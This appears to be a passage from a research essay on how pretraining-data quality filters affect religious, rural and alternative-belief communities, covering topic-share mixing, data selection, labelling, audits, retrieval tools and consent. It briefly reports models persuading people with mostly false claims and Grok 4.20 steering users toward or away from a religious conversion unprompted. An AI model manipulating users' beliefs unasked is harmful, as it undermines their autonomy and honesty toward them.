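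Religious people seem about as open as others to a model's arguments about conspiracy theories. Religiosity did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs changed in the experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand or in those by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues. But changing your mind about the moon landing rarely requires you to give up anything your church teaches, so we can't infer much from these results about how religious people would respond to a model that argued about doctrine or appealed to their faith.

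Studies of messages from people suggest that such appeals can work. Physics World's *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate* (2019) reports that climate facts from Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian, changed the minds of some evangelical sceptics. Syropoulos and Sparkman found that nearly 90% of American Christian leaders accept that humans are driving climate change, and that churchgoers who learned this reported taking steps to reduce its effects. Both messages combine a fact with an authority the audience trusts.

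Religious language can also backfire. *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern* reports an experiment in which over 3,300 Americans were randomly assigned to read that God controls the Earth's future, that humans do, or nothing at all. The message about God lowered concern about climate change. *How to Convince Christians to Take Action on Climate Change*, in Pacific Standard, describes another experiment in which 588 Christians read different articles, including one about God wanting people to use the Earth's resources and one about a duty to care for the planet. The researchers concluded that religious moral arguments can strengthen people's engagement with the environment. A model that knows only that its audience is Christian could easily choose the wrong theme, so knowledge of a community's teaching might matter most here.

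There is little evidence on religious appeals by models. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) tested replies to vaccine worries in which a model tried to build on an opinion the reader already held. Opinions about religion generally gave poor results. But one of them, that being an evangelical Christian helps people get ahead in the United States, would be hard for anyone to connect with vaccine safety, even someone who knows evangelicals well. The study also compared replies by asking people which of two was better, which does not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

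People may not want to hear about matters of faith from a machine, however much it knows. Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, cite earlier research in which exposure to robot preachers weakened religious commitment. But on social and political issues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models were more persuasive than a group of experts that included four world champion debaters. A fairer test of whether models can persuade religious people would compare a model with a congregation's own pastor.

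### Would weaker persuasion protect a community?

Some communities might prefer a model that is bad at persuading them. A small church could reasonably worry that a chatbot fluent in its scriptures could argue its teenagers out of their faith, and people with unusual beliefs may not want companies to get better at correcting them. If filtering makes models less persuasive, it may leave these groups freer to make up their own minds.

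A model's ignorance of a community doesn't reliably protect its members from persuasion, though. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro persuaded people with claims that were mostly false, and a missionary or political campaigner who wanted accurate claims could paste the community's texts into the prompt. Kadous and colleagues greatly improved models' religious advice with a one-page guide, and someone with worse intentions could also write one.

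Ordinary users are less likely to give a model the information it lacks. A nurse who asks why a Jehovah's Witness is refusing a blood transfusion probably won't supply the denomination's literature first. If the model was trained mainly on critics' accounts of the doctrine, it may give an explanation that the patient would reject, which may make the nurse's conversation with him worse. The same gap could affect a member of the denomination who asks for advice. Such gaps would therefore tend to harm people who want to understand a community more than people who set out to change it.

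Persuasion is more worrying when nobody has asked the model to persuade. Israelsen and colleagues found that when users mentioned feeling drawn to another religion, Grok 4.20 strongly encouraged or discouraged the change in more than 20% of its answers for every religion, though they did not measure whether such answers influence anyone. Better knowledge of a faith could make this kind of advice more convincing. Developers can limit such advice through post-training and instructions without keeping the model ignorant of the faith. Similarly, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it far worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly affected its ability to rebut them.

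## How could filtering be changed, and at what cost?

Developers could reserve part of their training data for writing that their filters now discard, publish what they remove, or let chatbots look up a community's own sources. All of this is technically feasible, and some of it already happens. But nobody seems to have tested whether changing a filter makes a model serve religious, rural or alternative-belief communities better, so the benefits are mostly guesswork. Researchers have measured some of the drawbacks.

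### A separate cutoff for each topic

A single quality cutoff applies the same minimum score to a page about football as to one about photosynthesis. Wettig and colleagues instead decided in advance how many tokens each combination of topic and format should supply, then filled each group with the pages in it that the quality classifier scored highest. The minimum score therefore varies from group to group.

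This procedure protects a subject only if someone gives that subject a generous share. The table applies the published shares to the 30 billion tokens the team selected from 200 billion.

| Rule for choosing pages | Religion | Industry, including farming | Social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FineWeb-Edu cutoff for all pages | 2.4 billion | 0.7 billion | 0.4 billion |
| One DCLM cutoff for all pages | 1.7 billion | 0.2 billion | 1.3 billion |
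| Separate cutoffs, with the web's own topic shares | 1.4 billion | 0.5 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Separate cutoffs, with shares tuned to two tests | 1.0 billion | 0.3 billion | 1.5 billion |

Filtering could use a separate cutoff for each topic, set so that the topic makes up the same share of the filtered text as it does of the web. This would leave less religious text than a single cutoff with either the DCLM or the FineWeb-Edu classifier, because both favour religion. It would leave twice as much text on industry and farming as DCLM does, but less than FineWeb-Edu does.

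The tuned shares cut text about religion by about a third but raised FineWeb-Edu's average test score by 2 points. Much of the gain comes from the mixture, since the same shares raised the average from 51.6% to 54.6% without a quality classifier. No model in the main results was trained with both separate cutoffs and the web's own topic shares.

Another experiment gives a rough idea of how much performance would be lost with that version. When Wettig and colleagues copied only FineWeb-Edu's topic shares and chose pages at random within each topic, the average rose by 0.8 points. Doing the same with DCLM's topic shares raised it by 0.2 points. If the effects of topic selection and page selection simply add up, a developer who kept the web's own topic shares might give up gains of about that size.

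Even a generous share for religion would not necessarily help believers' own writing. The tuned mixture multiplies each topic's share by each format's share. Religion gets 3.2% of tokens and audio transcripts get about 0.1%, so religious transcripts get about 1 million of the 30 billion tokens. If transcripts were as common in religion as in the data overall, there were about 240 million tokens of religious transcripts before filtering. To keep sermons, a developer would have to set a share for sermons specifically.

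### Who chooses the shares?

The *Olmo 3* developers also tuned their topic shares to tests. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the formula that they fit to the results of their tiny models. It predicts a model's error on each test *i*:

predicted error = *c*ᵢ + exp(*A*ᵢ₁*p*₁ + *A*ᵢ₂*p*₂ + …)

Each *p* is a topic's share, each *A* measures how much that topic raises or lowers the error, and *c* is the error that no mixture removes. The developers then look for the shares that give the lowest average error, while limiting how often any topic's text repeats and penalising mixtures that differ greatly from the original.

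The choice of tests therefore largely determines the shares. Chen and colleagues used 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. Adding one test of religious understanding might hardly change the mixture, because it would make up only 1/53 of the average. *Olmo 3* reports that emphasising question answering, mathematics or code in the tests produced mixtures that favoured that ability. Its final mixture for web text, which favours science and software, slightly lowered performance on 13 of 54 tasks.

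A minimum share would protect a subject more reliably. The method already accepts maximum shares, so a developer could add a rule such as "religion at least 4.8%" and use the fitted formula to estimate how much the rule would lower test scores before training a large model. None of these papers reports trying this.

Leaving the whole mixture untuned would make training much slower. In experiments with 64 groups of text, including code and academic papers, Chen and colleagues found that their best mixture matched the untuned one's performance in about a third of the training steps. Protecting one topic that makes up 5% of the web should slow training far less.

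Finding a new mixture takes comparatively little compute. *Olmo 3* gives a rule of thumb by which 24 topics need 120 tiny models, each with 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, training all 120 takes about 0.03% of the compute used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

Religion could also be split into smaller groups without starting again. Chen and colleagues freeze the relative shares of the topics that stay the same and recalculate only the rest. They recommend three runs per group, plus three more. With this method, dividing religion into four kinds of writing would take 18 runs instead of 84. In their own tests, freezing shares captured 95% of the gain from a full recalculation.

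### Selecting text that resembles the whole web

If quality filters favour a narrow kind of writing, one alternative is to select pages that match the web's own range of topics. Fan and Jaggi (2026) tested this as a control experiment in *DAiSy* and found no gain.

DAiSy chooses pages while the model trains. The developer supplies a small target set of documents, and the system estimates how much training on each candidate page would reduce the model's error on that set. It makes these estimates with a simple scoring formula that it keeps updating, which adds about 5.6% to the computation. The table gives results for models with 124 million parameters, and the ranges cover selections from 4, 16 or 64 times as much text as the model needed.

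| Target set | Average of eight tests | Error on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| None (random pages) | 43.2% | 2.89 |
| Pages spread over 16 web topics | 42.7% to 43.6% | 2.90 to 2.92 |
| Highly rated educational pages | 45.0% to 46.5% | 3.00 to 3.17 |
| Training questions from five of the tests | 45.2% to 48.5% | 3.00 to 3.28 |

In Fan and Jaggi's experiments, targeting the web's own topics produced nearly the same mixture and scores as choosing pages at random, which takes no extra work. Targeting educational pages raised scores but made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, increasing perplexity by up to 32%. They trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

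A more promising use would be to put a community's own writing in the target set, which nobody seems to have tried. In the multilingual experiments, however, DAiSy took about 80% of its text from Chinese, even though the target set was balanced across six languages and Chinese made up only half of the available text. The model got worse at predicting the other five languages. A target set that represented several faiths equally could likewise lead to a selection that favours one of them.

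### Changing the examples of good writing

Developers could also add sermons, farming forums or personal testimonies to the reference corpus. Suppose devotional pages make up 1% of the web. If they make up 0.2% of the reference corpus, an ideal classifier gives them a score of 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or 0.17. Raising that share to 1% would lift the score to 0.5, and raising it to 5% would lift the score to 0.83.

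Including only a few examples is therefore not enough. A filter that keeps a fixed 10% of pages must also drop another page for each one it lets in. Li and colleagues' comparison of reference corpora shows that the wrong examples can hurt model performance. Wettig and colleagues object that it is hard to set a precise preference for a particular kind of text by changing the reference corpus. Setting a share for that kind of text is more direct.

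Using a wider range of examples can still correct a filter that is far too narrow, as it seems to have done for the Tahakom team's Arabic classifier. The *Olmo 3* developers also widened their examples when they added chatbot conversations, but mainly towards that kind of conversation.

### Labels instead of deletion

A developer who is unsure about a page can keep it and attach a label, as Arnett and colleagues did with content warnings on moderately harmful historical texts. The label might identify the page as a sermon or note unsupported medical claims. A model trained this way could learn both what believers say and that the developer doubts it.

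Some evidence suggests that models can use such information. Wettig and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Tianyu Gao and others in which telling models the domain of each document during pretraining improved performance. The experiments with 4chan posts also suggest that a model can learn from offensive text and still be easy to steer away from producing it. None of these experiments labelled religious or alternative-belief writing as doubtful.

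Labels repeat the errors of the classifier that assigns them. If a toxicity classifier mistakes scripture for abuse, attaching a warning would keep the passage in the corpus but could teach the model the same mistake. Neutral labels describing a page's format and origin would avoid that problem, but they would not mark false claims. Labelled text also takes as much training time as any other text.

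### Publishing what filters remove

Outsiders can already check part of one recent filter, because Ai2 publishes *Olmo 3*'s data from both before and after quality-based selection and mixing. The earlier version, *Dolma 3 Pool*, contains over 9 trillion tokens. The preview on Hugging Face shows web addresses and a score for each topic, including religion.

This last stage is worth auditing because it left out at least two thirds of the 9.67 billion web documents that had passed every earlier step.

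An auditor could collect the web addresses of known congregations, farming groups or astrologers, find their pages in the pool and count how many reached the final mixture. A fair comparison would use other people's pages on the same topic and in the same format. If 30% of the community's pages and 33% of the comparison pages reached the final mixture, a sample of about 3,800 pages from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would need more pages if many came from the same few sites.

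The pool lacks the pages that earlier rules on length, symbols, language and repetition removed, so it can't show everything that was filtered out. To audit those rules, someone would have to rerun them on the original crawl and record why each rejected page failed. Developers could spare others this work by publishing the address of each rejected page and the reason it was removed.

Publishing removal rates for each community would give the public most of the information it needs without the risks of publishing the removed text itself. Releasing the text would put abuse and private information back into circulation, and an audit sorted by faith would also serve as a directory of believers' websites.

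### Looking up a faith's own sources

A chatbot can also look up missing knowledge when a user asks a question that needs it. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about Islam by sorting each one into one of nine types and sending it to a suitable tool. One tool looks up the exact wording of Quranic verses, and another retrieves legal texts and cites them in its answer. Questions about inheritance and zakat (obligatory alms) go to calculators that follow fixed rules. Where Sunni schools disagree about an inheritance, the calculator can show more than one result.

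| Test | Fanar alone | Fanar-Sadiq | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions about Islam | 48.2% | 65.4% | 56.6% |
| Questions asking for a religious ruling | 44.5% | 65.1% | 67.0% |
| Islamic culture | 72.5% | 85.5% | 84.4% |
| Islamic values | 83.2% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Inheritance | 63.5% | 72.2% | 94.5% |
| Average | 62.4% | 76.5% | 79.6% |

The tools improved the underlying model's scores on every test without changing its pretraining. With them, the model came close to Gemini 3 Pro, a general model, but did not beat it on average. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the system loses points on inheritance because it has to match a calculated answer to one of the multiple-choice options. Another language model graded the first two tests, so those scores are less certain.

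People have used the system about 1.9 million times in under a year, and they liked 77.4% of the 6,441 answers they rated. Ratings cover only about 0.3% of uses, so they may not represent everyone.

In a general chatbot, retrieval improves answers about a religion more than it improves everyday advice to its members, because the chatbot must first recognise that a question needs religious sources. On the Fanar platform, a classifier sends Islamic questions to Fanar-Sadiq and everything else to general assistants. It identifies about 92% of the questions that human annotators label Islamic. But a Muslim who asks for help with a message about a dishonest coworker may not mention Islam, and the question would probably go to a general assistant.

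Assistants built for one religion, such as Ansari, can be designed for users who share the faith, which solves that problem for people who choose to use them. They don't help a nurse, teacher or neighbour who asks a general chatbot about a patient's or friend's beliefs. They also need money and expertise that a small sect may not have.

Someone must also decide which sources a chatbot should rely on. Fanar-Sadiq's calculators follow Sunni law, so a Shia user could get a precise answer under the wrong rules. Its developers warn that it does not replace qualified scholars. An answer about alternative medicine could quote a homeopath's handbook accurately and still give dangerous advice. The chatbot should present the handbook as evidence of what homeopaths believe and base its advice on medical sources.

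### Weaker text, abuse and false claims

Every rejected page that a developer restores uses computing time or displaces another page. If Wettig and colleagues had added back all 7.2 billion religious tokens that FineWeb-Edu rejected, their selection of 30 billion tokens would have grown by 24%. Few developers would accept that increase for one subject, and much of the extra text would presumably be repetitive or badly written.

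Cutting repeated copies may be the least harmful way to make room for rejected pages. In an example from *Olmo 3*, the top 5% of pages appear seven times. In a topic with 100 billion tokens, the fifth, sixth and seventh copies would take up 15 billion tokens, enough to fit over a third of the rejected bottom 40%. Chen and colleagues cite research in which repeating text up to four times did almost no harm, and further repetition brought diminishing returns. Replacing the last few copies with new pages might therefore do little harm, although the *Olmo 3* developers chose their limit of seven by experiment.

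Relaxing a quality filter would also let in more abusive and false text, though perhaps less than expected, because the quality filters researchers have tested are poor at catching either. Lowering the cutoff for all text would increase the amount of abuse and falsehood roughly in proportion to everything else.

Reserving space for particular communities carries a more specific risk of adding harmful text. A quota for alternative-health writing would add false medical claims almost by definition, and one for conspiracy forums would add some hateful text. A model needs some of this text to explain what believers think, but even a small amount is enough for it to learn to recommend bleach as a cure. A small, labelled sample seems more defensible than a share equal to the community's presence on the web. A larger share of sermons or farming forums would do less harm.

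### Communities that do not want their writing used

Some people would rather have their pages left out of training data. A quality filter that rejects those pages happens to do what they want, and a developer who changes the filter to include them without asking may wrong the people the change was meant to help. Religious publishers may object even to projects with a charitable purpose, as the Jehovah's Witnesses did when they refused to let Masakhane use their translations.

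Current practice offers limited protection. When the *Olmo 3* developers collected academic PDFs, their crawler identified itself, obeyed robots.txt files and did not bypass paywalls. But whoever runs a website controls its robots.txt file, so a member of a congregation who posts on Reddit has no say in what Reddit's file allows. A denomination's leaders might also welcome the use of texts that some of their members consider too sacred to be used this way.

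Privacy is another concern, because community writing is often about named people. A parish bulletin may list parishioners who are ill and ask others to pray for them. The *Olmo 3* developers checked their PDFs for documents that link medical or other personal information to an individual, and asked whether that type of document was meant for the public. This step removed 4.9% of the remaining PDFs. That rule is hard to apply to a bulletin, since the church may have posted it online with only its own members in mind. Developers who wanted to keep more parish writing would need a similar check for web pages.

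Asking permission is realistic when a community has an organisation that publishes its texts. A developer could agree with a church or a farmers' union on what to include, and pay for it. But nobody can consent on behalf of everyone in an online forum about alien abduction. It may be more respectful there to leave the posts out of training and let a chatbot open the public forum when a user asks about it. If an author later deletes a post, it will also disappear from future answers, which is much harder to achieve once a model has been trained on it.
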